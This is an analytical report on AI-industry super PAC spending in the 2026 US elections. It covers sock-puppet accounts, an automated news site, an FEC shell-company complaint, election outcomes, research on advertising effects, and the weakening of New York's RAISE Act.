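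That same month Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, called OpenAI a funder in a text message to a reporter at Transformer, Obsolete reported. OpenAI again denied it. Leamer may have meant Brockman, but outsiders can't check because the non-profit does not publish its donors. Congressional offices seem to largely ignore the distinction between Brockman and OpenAI. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, said they routinely describe Leading the Future's goals as OpenAI's.

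Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published in November 2026, concluded that more than 80 influencers on X had probably been paid to promote articles about AI. Their links sent readers to the articles through a tracking address that included a code for the influencer and the campaign. Other traces tied the address to Urban Legend, a marketing firm whose terms provide for paying influencers by the click or sign-up. Urban Legend declined to comment.

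There is good evidence that Urban Legend ran these campaigns, but little evidence about who its clients were. Across at least two dozen campaigns on AI, only one post was labeled as an advertisement and mentioned Build American AI. One of the most common themes was that Anthropic and OpenAI were too "woke", an odd message for a network that Brockman helped fund. Other campaigns promoted chip sales to China. Urban Legend may have had several clients with conflicting aims, and Build American AI may have bought only one of the campaigns.

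### Anonymous accounts and a bought list

In June 2026 Lorenz and Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group The Midas Project, connected Build American AI to two sock puppets, accounts whose operators pretend to be someone else. One account on X, "Doomers are dumb", mocked people who worry about AI. The other, "John Doomer", posed as one of them. It replied to a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle and the words "we don't call 911", and it boasted of mailing dryer lint to technology companies to clog their data centers' cooling systems.

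The rifle post appeared two weeks before an attack on Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Obsolete reported that people associated with Leading the Future had blamed similar rhetoric for violence against Altman. If their own network was involved in the account, it was helping to produce the kind of rhetoric they blamed.

Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* went further and accused the super PAC of paying for the posts. It named Leading the Future's co-leader Josh Vlasto and the OpenAI executive Jason Kwon among those who had spread the accounts' content. Sharing a post does not prove that someone ordered it, and nothing in these reports of the investigation connects the posts to the attack. Build American AI said that the accounts were not a core part of its strategy, which falls short of a denial.

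Johnston also found pornographic bot accounts boosting posts from groups close to Leading the Future. This proves less, since anyone can buy bots.

In September, for *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) collected more than 10,000 posts on X attacking people who warn about AI. Much of the activity came from accounts tied to the White House, Andreessen Horowitz, Leading the Future and similar groups. But Johnston searched for accounts that were pushing these attacks, so the sample can't show how common such opinions were among everyone else. Several commentators with no known ties to the industry also posted heavily. People who work in the same field and agree with each other often say the same things in the same week without coordinating. Johnston also acknowledges that groups warning about AI are well funded and trying hard to reach the public.

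Build American AI has pointed to more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* calculated from Google and Meta data that the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on advertisements asking people to sign up, or about a dollar per name. Many advocacy groups build their lists this way, and the people on this one presumably did sign. But the list's size is a poor measure of enthusiasm, because clicking on an advertisement takes a few seconds.

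### The Wire by Acutus

In April 2026 Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, received an email about an AI bill in Tennessee from Michael Chen, supposedly a reporter for The Wire by Acutus, a news site with no named editors or writers. Chen, who almost certainly did not exist, would only do an interview in writing. PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* describes a similar email about "escalating anti-AI radicalism" that the group, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, received in February.

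Johnston's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* showed that the site was largely automated. A program that detects AI writing classified 69 percent of its 94 articles as fully machine-written and another 28 percent as partly so. Such programs make mistakes, but the site's own code also contained a button for generating a draft and fields for an "AI interviewer". According to the public database, the typical article went from the first correction to the last in 44 seconds, and someone published it 10 seconds later. The site published 42 of the articles even though its automated reviewer had marked them as needing revision.

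Who paid for the site is less clear. Johnston found only four posts on X that linked to it, and Patrick Hynes, president of the public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, had written or shared two of them. Many of the site's articles favored the interests of Novus's clients, which included Targeted Victory, the consulting firm founded by Leading the Future's co-leader Zac Moffatt. About 15 percent of the articles dealt with AI, and their arguments resembled the super PAC's. Johnston inferred from this that Leading the Future appeared to be funding the site. Futurism called the connection "not a smoking gun", which was fair at the time, because a firm can have many clients, and those clients can have clients of their own.

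Leading the Future's answer strengthened the evidence of a connection. The group said it had not known about the site, that a vendor had apparently used it "without our knowledge", and that it had ended the vendor's contract. Someone working for the network therefore did use Acutus, but it is still unproven whether the network's leaders knew or whether its money was meant for that purpose. Most of the articles were about subjects that had little to do with AI, such as drug prices and Senate races. PauseAI's statement that the trail of ownership appears to lead back to OpenAI goes well beyond the evidence. OpenAI also distanced itself from the site, which had published nothing new by August, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026).

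### The complaint about shell companies

Leading the Future blamed an unnamed vendor for Acutus. On 5 May 2026, less than two weeks after Johnston's investigation of the site appeared, Campaign Legal Center filed an FEC complaint against the network's super PACs Think Big and American Mission. The group, which supports stricter campaign finance rules, alleged that the super PACs were hiding the names of nearly all their vendors.

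A super PAC must report whom it pays and for what. If it hires a genuine advertising agency, it can generally list the agency and leave out the camera crew and editors the agency pays. But it may not set up a company merely to pass its payments on to the firms doing the work. If it does, it must report those firms too, as Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* explains.

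Suppose Think Big spends $1 million on a race, with $800,000 going to a television buyer, $150,000 to a production company and $50,000 to a consultant. Normally the FEC report would list all three payments. If Think Big instead sends the $1 million to a new company, which then pays the other three, the report lists only the payment to that company. The public still learns how much Think Big spent and on which candidate, but not who did the work or how much each was paid.

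Campaign Legal Center's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that both committees did this, based on their spending reports through April:

| Super PAC | Total spending | Company it paid | Paid to that company | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think Big | $6,715,802 | Lantern Production Consultants LLC | $6,499,447 | 96.8% |
| American Mission | $4,366,188 | Summit Ridge Media Group LLC | $4,123,003 | 94.4% |

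(Elsewhere the complaint puts American Mission's payments at $4,152,882. The total for the two companies is above $10.5 million either way.)

Both companies were formed on 30 October 2025, about five weeks before American Mission's first independent expenditures. Their addresses are mail centers in Nevada, they have no websites, and they appear to have no clients outside the network. Summit Ridge was registered in Delaware, and its only other known political customer is a Florida committee that Leading the Future funds. American Mission reported paying Summit Ridge for television production, digital advertising, text messages, consulting, website services and banking fees.

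The mail centers prove little, since American Mission itself uses a private mailbox. The matching dates and the range of services are harder to explain. A new company could supply all those services by hiring other firms, but then the FEC would have to decide whether it was acting as an independent contractor or as an extension of the super PAC. The complaint's answer is an inference from public records, made without the companies' contracts or bank statements, which an investigation could obtain.

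Campaign Legal Center suggests two reasons for secrecy. Vendors may not want the public to know that they work against AI regulation, and political firms often lose business if they serve both parties. The second seems more likely to matter here, because a Democratic firm hired by Think Big would be working for a network that also backs Republicans. A super PAC might also want to keep its rivals from learning which vendors it uses. None of these reasons would excuse it from the reporting rule.

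The sums grew after the complaint. Citation Needed counted $37.6 million in independent expenditures by the network over the whole campaign. If the two companies' share stayed about the same, they would have received more than $30 million.

Complaints of this kind have a poor record at the FEC. Four of its six commissioners must agree before it can investigate, and no party may hold more than three seats. ABC News' *A new mystery firm enters Trump's orbit* reported during the 2024 campaign that divisions among the commissioners had blocked almost 30 investigations of Trump's campaigns that the agency's lawyers had recommended. One complaint, since closed, alleged that limited liability companies concealed millions of dollars in payments to vendors and members of Trump's family. The law also keeps a complaint confidential until the FEC closes the case, which often takes more than a year. A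 ruling against Think Big and American Mission would probably have come too late for 2026 voters.

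## Did the spending win elections?

Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million to keep Alex Bores out of Congress, and Bores lost. But Micah Lasher, who beat him for the nomination, wanted much the same rules. Lasher had co-sponsored the same New York AI safety law as Bores and supported a moratorium on data centers. Leading the Future's rival, Public First, spent even more on the race, and its candidate lost.

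### New York's 12th District

Jerrold Nadler, first elected to the House in 1992, decided not to run again. His Manhattan district is safely Democratic, so the primary on 23 June 2026 would in practice choose his successor. Eight Democrats ran. According to Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D)*, four of them led in polling, fundraising and local coverage by April: State Assembly members Bores and Lasher, the lawyer George Conway, and Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy.

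Lasher had advantages unrelated to AI. Nadler endorsed him in February. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg supported him with $10 million, which must have gone to an outside group because the law limits gifts to candidates. Rogelberg describes Lasher as the favorite.

Six days before the vote, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reported more than $7 million in AI money against Bores and more than $10 million for him. Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire and Anthropic investor, had pledged another $3.5 million to help Bores.

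The final figure for spending against Bores is about $8.2 million, all of it from Think Big, Leading the Future's Democratic arm. Figures for spending in his favor vary more. Citation Needed credits Jobs and Democracy PAC, Public First's Democratic arm, with $13.2 million, while Transformer's count was $15.03 million by 1 December. Both trackers use FEC filings, but a super PAC reports a large purchase within a day or two and then again in its regular report, and it can amend either report, so two careful counts can disagree, especially if one is older.

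Larsen's super PAC and Guardrails Alliance also supported Bores. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reports that three groups together spent nearly $19 million for him. Sledge's total of $21.3 million for the race covers only the two main networks, while Rogelberg's $27 million also includes the smaller groups.

Lasher won with 39 percent of the vote. Bores finished about 5,000 votes behind him, according to The Information, and Schlossberg was a distant third. "I won't be taking my cues from either of you," Lasher told the two AI companies from the podium.

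### Whose defeat was it?

Leading the Future did not claim credit for Bores's defeat. When Axios asked about it for *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, co-leader Josh Vlasto said only that the group would keep backing candidates who supported a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails". Nathan Calvin of Encode, which supports AI safety laws, said the group's silence showed it knew it had not caused the result.

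Brad Carson of Public First called the primary a "tactical defeat" and hoped it would win support for his side's program. Bores similarly told his opponents in his concession speech that the race had set an example, but "not the one they intended". In October he still argued that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarized an interview in The Intercept.

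Adam Kovacevich of the technology trade group Chamber of Progress thought both sides had failed. Leading the Future had not stopped a supporter of AI regulation from winning, and Public First could not claim to have elected a champion of its cause.

Calvin makes the strongest claim, that the attack nearly put Bores in Congress. He says Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. That is a poor baseline, because most state legislators are little known when a congressional primary begins, and Bores might have risen in the polls anyway. But without the attack he would have had far less national coverage, and Public First probably would not have spent most of its Democratic money on him.

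Bores may still have lost because of the advertisements themselves. Lasher won by about 5,000 votes, so the advertisements could have decided the race by switching about 2,500 people from Bores to Lasher. Leading the Future would then have spent roughly $3,300 per switched vote, which is a terrible price, but an effect of that size is not implausible.

Leading the Future's attack on Bores also provoked outside support for him. Its $8.2 million and Bloomberg's $10 million brought outside spending against Bores to about $18 million, compared with about $19 million for him. The two campaigns were nearly equal in size and probably cancelled much of each other's effect, but the publicity helped Bores more than it helped Lasher. Leading the Future probably made the race closer than it would have been if the network had ignored Bores.

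### The quieter primaries

The AI groups did better in primaries that attracted less attention. The Texas Tribune reported that American Mission, Leading the Future's Republican arm, spent about $372,000 on an advertisement for Chris Gober, who won the Republican nomination for an open House seat in Texas.

On 26 May, AI-backed candidates won all four of the Texas runoffs listed in the anonymous tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*:

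| District and party | Winner | AI group that helped | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9th, Republican | Alex Mealer | Public First | $708,000 | 69–31 |
| 35th, Republican | Carlos De La Cruz | Public First | $1.49 million | 58–42 |
| 33rd, Democratic | Colin Allred | Public First | $400,000 | 55–45 |
| 19th, Republican | Tom Sell | Leading the Future | $579,000 | 66–34 |

One network backed three of the four winners in what the tracker calls a sweep for AI-backed candidates, and its rival backed the fourth. The margins also make it unlikely that AI money decided most of these races. Mealer won by 38 points, a larger margin than $708,000 of advertising usually produces. Voters already knew Allred, a former congressman and the Democratic nominee for the Senate in 2024.

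Leading the Future looked for open or contested primaries in seats that the party holding them was likely to keep. Fox News reported that the group pledged $1.5 million for Republicans in Georgia's 1st District, Montana's 1st and Iowa's 4th, all reliably Republican at the time. In Massachusetts, Think Big spent more than $700,000 to support Dan Koh in a Democratic primary where he led by 15 to 20 points, according to White.

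The technology industry did worse in Illinois. Fortune (2026) reported that AI and crypto groups "spent big and lost often" in the state's March primaries. The largest known loss, however, was by the crypto network Fairshake, which spent about $10 million against Juliana Stratton in the Democratic Senate primary. She won by nearly eight points. Headlines about "tech money" that summer often grouped AI and crypto together, although the two industries had different records.

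Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, won a state Senate contest in June after refusing to drop an AI transparency bill under White House pressure and criticizing AI super PACs throughout his campaign. His victory shows that a Republican could survive a quarrel with the White House over AI, but it is weaker evidence that he could have survived $8 million in hostile advertising.

White's *Election results* compares primary spending by crypto and AI groups with the outcomes in 88 seats where they had been active. The spending achieved its purpose in 80 of them, or 91 percent. But $37.6 million of the $133.8 million spent, or 28 percent, was on the losing side. About half of that $37.6 million was spent supporting Bores and more than a quarter opposing Stratton, in two of the groups' most expensive primaries.

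### How much the groups spent

Published totals for AI election spending differ by tens of millions of dollars. Some cover one network and others the whole industry, and some were out of date within weeks. The earliest dated figure in the table below is an OpenSecrets count that WYSU (2026) reported just before the Manhattan primary.

| Date | Count | What it covers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 June 2026 | OpenSecrets, in WYSU | Leading the Future | $23.5 million |
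| 26 June 2026 | Transformer, in Rogelberg | AI super PACs on both sides | More than $50 million |
| 29 October 2026 | Sledge | The two main networks, primaries only | $50.7 million |
| 3 November 2026 | White | All AI groups, 68 House and Senate seats | $79 million |
| Undated, after mid-October | Citation Needed | Leading the Future | $37.6 million |
| Undated | Citation Needed | Public First | $23.3 million |

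The last two figures add up to $60.9 million, so about $18 million of White's total came from smaller groups such as Larsen's super PAC, Guardrails Alliance and Alliance for a Better Future. Sledge's figure of $50.7 million for primaries leaves about $10 million of the $60.9 million for the general election. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports a WIRED estimate of roughly the same amount for Leading the Future alone.

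The party balance of the AI groups' spending depends heavily on one Manhattan primary. White counted $50.2 million in AI spending that benefited Democrats and $28.8 million that benefited Republicans. But about $27 million of the Democratic figure was spent for or against Bores in that primary. This includes the $8.2 million spent against him, because defeating one Democrat in a primary helps another. Outside that race, AI groups spent more to help Republicans than Democrats.

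### Holding back in November

Sledge found that only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general elections by 26 October, mostly in safe seats. Its committees reported $34 million in cash.

The final share was somewhat higher because the network kept spending in the last week. The $4.8 million it spent supporting one Senate candidate in South Carolina was about 8 percent of what the two networks spent all year, though some of that money went toward her primary runoff. Even so, the two networks largely stayed out of the races that decided which party would control Congress.

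Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told The Intercept that the companies had underestimated how much people despised data centers. The networks may well have feared that their support would embarrass a candidate. But they also had less to gain in November, because a group that wants votes from both parties has little reason to help one take the majority, and the big party super PACs were already spending heavily in close races. Leading the Future already preferred safe seats in the spring, before the Manhattan primary, so the backlash can explain only part of that preference.

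Leading the Future had money to spare, ending the campaign with just over $20 million, but a lack of money probably limited its rival, Public First. Public First's Democratic arm had only $670,390 left on 30 September, after spending most of its budget on Bores. An earlier, undated snapshot in Citation Needed's *Networks* puts Public First's committees at $20.8 million. Their total had risen by only $2.5 million by the later count, while Leading the Future's rose by almost $13 million over the same period.

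Sam Altman of OpenAI said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan. OpenAI's president was one of Leading the Future's largest donors.

### South Carolina and the other close races

Leading the Future put more money behind Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, than behind any other candidate in a competitive general election. She had taken the seat of her brother, Lindsey Graham, after he died that year. With President Trump's support, she beat Representative Ralph Norman in a runoff on 25 August. A group financed by solar entrepreneurs and venture capitalists also spent $1 million on the runoff to help her, according to Inside Climate News' *Super PAC Targeting Conservatives Against Clean Energy Touts Fifth Republican Primary Win*.

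Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. South Carolina had not elected a Democrat to the Senate since 1998.

Published figures for spending on Graham range from $1.2 million to $5.2 million. Citation Needed published the lowest figure before the final advertising push. White reported nearly $4.1 million on 4 November, Stan reported $4.8 million the next day, and Citation Needed's later page on the network lists $5.2 million. The highest figure may include the $374,286 that American Mission spent to support her brother, Lindsey Graham, since that amount is close to the gap between the last two figures. Late filings could also explain the gap.

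White's list of competitive races called by the morning after the election includes nine in which AI groups had spent money, either in the general election or in the primary before it:

| Race | AI spending | Candidate it helped | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future, $4.8 million | Darline Graham (R) | Lost |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, just over $1 million | Mike Rogers (R) | Lost |
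| Alabama 2nd District | Public First, $960,000 in the primary | Rhett Marques (R) | Lost |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 | Susan Collins (R) | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future, $509,000 in the primary | Laurie Buckhout (R) | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 | Don Davis (D) | Won |
| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $171,000 | Ashley Hinson (R) | Lost |
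| Kansas Senate | AI groups, $81,000 | Roger Marshall (R) | Lost |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First, $600,000; You Can Push Back, $977,000 in the primary | Manny Rutinel (D) | Won |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First, $263,000 in the primary | Pete Ricketts (R) | Won |

Public First called Graham's defeat "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", Stan reported. But Public First's own record was mixed. It helped Rutinel unseat a Republican congressman and Ricketts keep his seat. It also backed Marques, who lost in a district that Republicans had redrawn in their favor, and Bores, the candidate it had spent the most on, who had lost in June.

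The results in the table follow party much more closely than they follow AI policy. Both Democrats won, and seven of the eight Republicans lost, whether their backers wanted light regulation or safeguards. Ricketts, the only Republican to win, ran against an independent, not a Democrat.

Montana's 1st District was one of the reliably Republican seats where Leading the Future had chosen a candidate in the spring, Aaron Flint. But the race was still too close to call the morning after the election.

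### Fairshake's 92 percent

Fairshake put $154.5 million into the 2026 elections, about twice as much as all the AI groups combined. Afterward its spokesman told the newsletter *Crypto In America* that the network had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or 92 percent.

White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, sorted the races by how competitive they were. Her count differs slightly from Fairshake's, with 84 wins in 92 races:

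| Type of race | Wins | Races | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairshake's candidate was a clear or likely favorite | 74 | 74 | 100% |
| Competitive | 10 | 18 | 56% |
| All | 84 | 92 | 91% |

Fairshake's overall win rate is high because its candidates were expected to win four-fifths of the races. It won only slightly more than half of the competitive races. It lost three of the four competitive general elections, which implies that it won about nine of the 14 competitive primaries.

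A network can raise its win rate at little cost by spending on safe races. White found that crypto groups spent about $150,000 in each of 26 seats. Suppose a network wins 10 of 18 competitive races, then spends $150,000 on each of 26 candidates who cannot lose. Its win rate rises from 56 percent to 82 percent, or 36 wins in 44 races. The additional spending totals $3.9 million and does not change the result of any race.

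Fairshake looks less successful when measured by dollars, because about half its money backed losing candidates. But a dollar count can mislead too, because one very large race can dominate it. In White's tally on 4 November, crypto and AI groups together had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of competitive races and $28.3 million on the winning side. Crypto groups spent more than $64 million of the losing money on a failed attempt to keep Sherrod Brown of Ohio out of the Senate. Excluding Ohio, crypto and AI groups spent more on winners than on losers, though they still lost most of the races.

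A win rate also depends on what counts as winning. Citation Needed's *Elections* generally treats a goal as achieved if a candidate the industry supported won or one it opposed lost. Leading the Future succeeded in Manhattan by that rule, even though the winner held nearly the same views on AI as the loser. The rule is reasonable for a tracker that has to classify hundreds of purchases, but it doesn't take the candidates' views into account.

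### Why close races don't settle it

Competitive races are a fairer test than safe ones, but a 10–8 record in them still doesn't show how much the money affected the results. Measuring that effect would require knowing how the same 18 races would have ended without the spending.

A group's win record doesn't show whether its spending worked, because groups choose which races to enter, partly based on private polls. A group that enters only close races in which its candidate is gaining will have a good record even if its advertisements do nothing. Selection can also make effective advertisements look useless, since a group that spends on candidates already in trouble will have a bad record.

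The ratings used to define a close race also came late in the campaign. Citation Needed uses ratings from the *Cook Political Report*, an independent election forecaster, dated 20 October for the Senate and 23 October for the House. Most of the year's advertising had run by then. If a group's early spending turned a close race into a comfortable one, the race would be listed as safe and the spending would seem to have made no difference. An attack that weakened a safe incumbent could likewise create a close race that the group then lost.

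National swings complicate the test further. Yglesias (2026), in *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms*, notes that the national climate turned out a little more than four points more Democratic than public information had suggested. A Republican who would have led by two points in an ordinary year would trail by two after an unexpected four-point shift. If advertisements funded by AI money then improved her margin by one point, she would still lose by one, and the race would count as a defeat even though the advertisements worked. A Democrat in a similar race could win even if the advertisements supporting him had no effect.

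A better comparison would be between each candidate's result and those of similar candidates the same group did not help. Turning Point USA, a conservative organization, invested heavily in Arizona, Nevada and New Hampshire, and nearly all its prominent candidates there lost. Its leaders and allies defended it by pointing out that many Republicans without its backing had lost by similar margins, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Turning Point USA Bet On the Midterms and Lost* (2026). But if the candidates it helped did no better than the others, it is hard to see what the help achieved.

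For the AI groups, the comparison would be between Graham's result and those of Republican Senate candidates in states that leaned the same way. A difference of a point or two could still come from the candidates themselves, because Graham was a new senator running in her late brother's place and few Republicans elsewhere were in a similar position.

### What experiments on advertising have found

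Researchers can avoid most of these problems by randomly choosing who sees an advertisement. The political scientists Alan Gerber, James Gimpel, Donald Green and Daron Shaw did this in 2006 with the re-election campaign of Governor Rick Perry of Texas. The campaign let them randomize when its television advertisements started in each media market and how heavily they ran. Interviewers polled about 1,000 registered voters a day by telephone during the experiment. The heaviest week of advertising raised Perry's support by about five percentage points, but most of that gain disappeared within about a week.

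That finding suggests that a group should save its money for the final days, although by then its opponents are advertising too and most voters in a general election have made up their minds. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on persuading voters in American general elections, including nine of their own. Their best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero.

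Most of those experiments tested mail, phone calls and visits from canvassers, so they are weaker evidence about television. Kalla and Broockman did find effects when campaigns contacted voters long before the election, but these effects faded, as they had in Texas. The two also found that campaigns could persuade people in primaries and ballot-measure contests, where a party label does not tell voters which side to take.

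In a 2022 study of television advertising in general elections from 2000 to 2018, John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw compared neighboring counties that saw different amounts of advertising because they were in different media markets. Having more ads than the other side helped candidates for every office they examined, but much more in races below the presidency, probably because voters know less about those candidates. Comparing neighbors removes many of the other differences between counties, but the study is not a true experiment because campaigns choose which markets to buy.

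In 59 earlier experiments, published in 2020, Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Vavreck showed about 34,000 people advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign. On average, an advertisement moved their choice of candidate by less than one percentage point. Attacks and promotional advertisements both had small effects. Seeing an advertisement twenty times on television may affect voters differently from watching it in a survey, and opinions about Trump and Hillary Clinton were unusually firm, so an unknown House candidate might gain or lose more.

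Given these studies, AI money probably didn't change many results in November. About 1.7 million people voted in South Carolina in the 2022 midterms, so one point of margin there is about 17,000 votes. Leading the Future's $4.8 million might have moved the margin that much if Andrews's side had not responded, but few Senate races are close enough for one point to change the result.

A group with money has a better chance of changing the result in a primary, where a few hundred thousand dollars of unanswered advertising could decide a close race. Bores's race was unusual because few House primaries attract $19 million in response or weeks of national news, so it doesn't show that such spending generally does little. The results of quieter primaries are, on their own, weak evidence of the spending's effect, since the groups often supported candidates who were already ahead.

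The networks could measure their own effect by withholding advertisements from randomly selected markets or households. If a super PAC found that its advertisements did very little, it would have no reason to tell its donors or the politicians it hoped to impress.

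## Did the spending change what lawmakers do?

A super PAC can change policy without changing an election result if lawmakers believe it could change one. A state senator who has watched an industry spend $8 million against a colleague may decide to work on housing instead of AI. That decision would not show up in vote totals, and the senator would have good reason to give another explanation for it.

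### How money can work without winning

Critics of the AI groups worry most about this kind of deterrence. White thinks much of the crypto groups' leverage in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of them. If AI money works the same way, lawmakers are likely to drop or soften AI bills after the groups attack a colleague, and those planning to run for higher office are likely to do so more often than those about to retire.

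A group can also reward its allies by spending on lawmakers who were going to win anyway. If those lawmakers vote the way the group wants, that doesn't show the spending influenced them, because groups pick lawmakers who already agree with them. A lawmaker who changed position after the spending would be better evidence.

Kalla and Broockman tested access more directly in a 2016 study. They worked with an advocacy group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. The group randomly told some offices that the visitors were donors and others only that they were constituents. Offices that expected donors were more than three times as likely to offer a meeting with the member of Congress or a senior aide. The head of a $100 million network presumably gets even better access, though access does not guarantee that a lawmaker will vote the way a donor wants.

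Money can also influence which question lawmakers argue about. Once Congress is debating what a single national AI law should contain, the companies have largely won the argument over whether to have one. A clause that appeared in a group's advertising before it appeared in bills would be a sign of this influence, but lawmakers could also have adopted the clause because the argument for it was good.

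The crypto industry's earlier election spending is an example of how hard these effects are to separate. In July 2025, eight months after Fairshake's first big election, Congress passed the GENIUS Act, which set federal rules for stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar. Eighteen Senate Democrats voted for it, including Ruben Gallego and Elissa Slotkin, whom Fairshake had helped with about $10 million each. But Fairshake had backed both because it expected them to be friendly to the industry, and the other 16 had not received help on that scale. Some of those 16 may have feared that Fairshake would spend against them as it had against Sherrod Brown, while others may have thought that stablecoins needed rules.

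### The bills nobody introduced

Deterrence is hard to measure because a bill that nobody introduces leaves no record. Suppose 40 state legislators introduced AI safety bills in 2025, and rising public concern would have led 100 to do so in 2026. If attack advertisements scared off 30 of them, the number would still rise from 40 to 70, and the advertisements would seem to have failed.

Interviews would help only a little, since few politicians admit to fearing a donor. Requests to a legislature's drafting office would be better evidence, but most states keep them confidential. Researchers could instead compare retiring legislators with ambitious ones, or states where the AI groups were active with similar states where they were not.

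The spending did not stop states from regulating AI altogether. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI, six months after the president warned them not to. Illinois had recently passed a safety bill for frontier models, the most advanced AI systems, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. By then, the attack on Alex Bores had been under way for half a year. Legislators may still have written weaker bills than they wanted to, a form of deterrence that is more plausible than a complete stop but harder to detect.

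### The RAISE Act goes to the governor

New York's RAISE Act, which Bores wrote with state senator Andrew Gounardes, is a better test because its text changed in public while its opponents were spending. Bores gave the largest AI companies a draft in the fall of 2024 and another that December. In Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, he recalled that some companies engaged closely with the drafts, while California venture capital groups offered no real edits and later spent money to kill the bill.

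The version introduced in March 2025 included yearly independent audits and whistleblower protections. The legislature removed both before passing the bill in June. It kept a ban on releasing any model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation.

Industry groups fought the bill in the legislature and lost, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025). They then turned to Governor Kathy Hochul, who had until the end of the year to act. A New York governor can sign a bill on condition that the legislature later passes changes to it, known as chapter amendments. This gave opponents another chance to rewrite the bill, in private talks with far fewer people.

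The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 that year. Transformer found that it also spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. Its Google advertisements about the RAISE Act appeared more than six million times. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported that Alphabet and Meta also lobbied on the bill. The trade groups NetChoice and Chamber of Progress asked Hochul to veto the bill.

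Both sides also raised money for Hochul's re-election. The investor Ron Conway, a Leading the Future donor who opposed the bill, and the industry association Tech:NYC each held a fundraiser for her. Bores co-hosted one on 3 October that brought in nearly $250,000, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Sources told The American Prospect that Hochul had let the bill sit on her desk to extract as much as possible from both sides.

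### What Hochul changed

On 9 December 2025, Hochul sent the sponsors a new version of the bill. Sources who had seen it told Axios that it crossed out the original text and substituted language taken almost word for word from California's SB 53 (*N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*, 2025). She reportedly threatened a veto if the sponsors refused, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

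The two sides settled ten days later, and Hochul signed the bill on 19 December. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) and Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* describe what survived:

| Subject | Passed in June 2025 | Hochul's proposal | Final deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Over $100 million in computing costs | Over $500 million in revenue | Over $500 million in revenue |
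| Models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No release | No ban | No ban |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Largest fine, first violation | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Largest fine, later violations | $30 million | $1 million | $3 million |

The restored 72-hour deadline is a limited victory because it covers fewer incidents than the June version did. That version required companies to report warning signs, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Under the final deal, a theft generally counts only if it leads to death or injury, the San Francisco Public Press found. Companies must report faster than in California, but often only after harm that an earlier report might have prevented.

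The sponsors also won a requirement that large developers disclose their owners, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules. Bores said the deal proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". Hochul signed the amended text on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

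### Whose requests did the changes match?

Part of the industry had asked for Hochul's biggest change. A Tech:NYC representative had told The New York Times that the group wanted the bill to look more like California's law. When Hochul signed it, Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment with California's law as a step toward "reducing patchwork policy". Her proposal also removed key provisions that the industry opposed, according to Bloomberg Government's *NY’s Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025). The trade groups that wanted a veto did not get one, and nobody in the industry had asked for the new office or the shorter deadline.

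Gounardes said the sponsors "felt a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists during the talks. His account is good evidence that the industry influenced the law, but it doesn't show that election spending did. California's governor had vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, before any AI super PAC network existed, and the industry had weakened SB 53 through ordinary lobbying. Hochul could have yielded to the same arguments even if there had been no super PAC.

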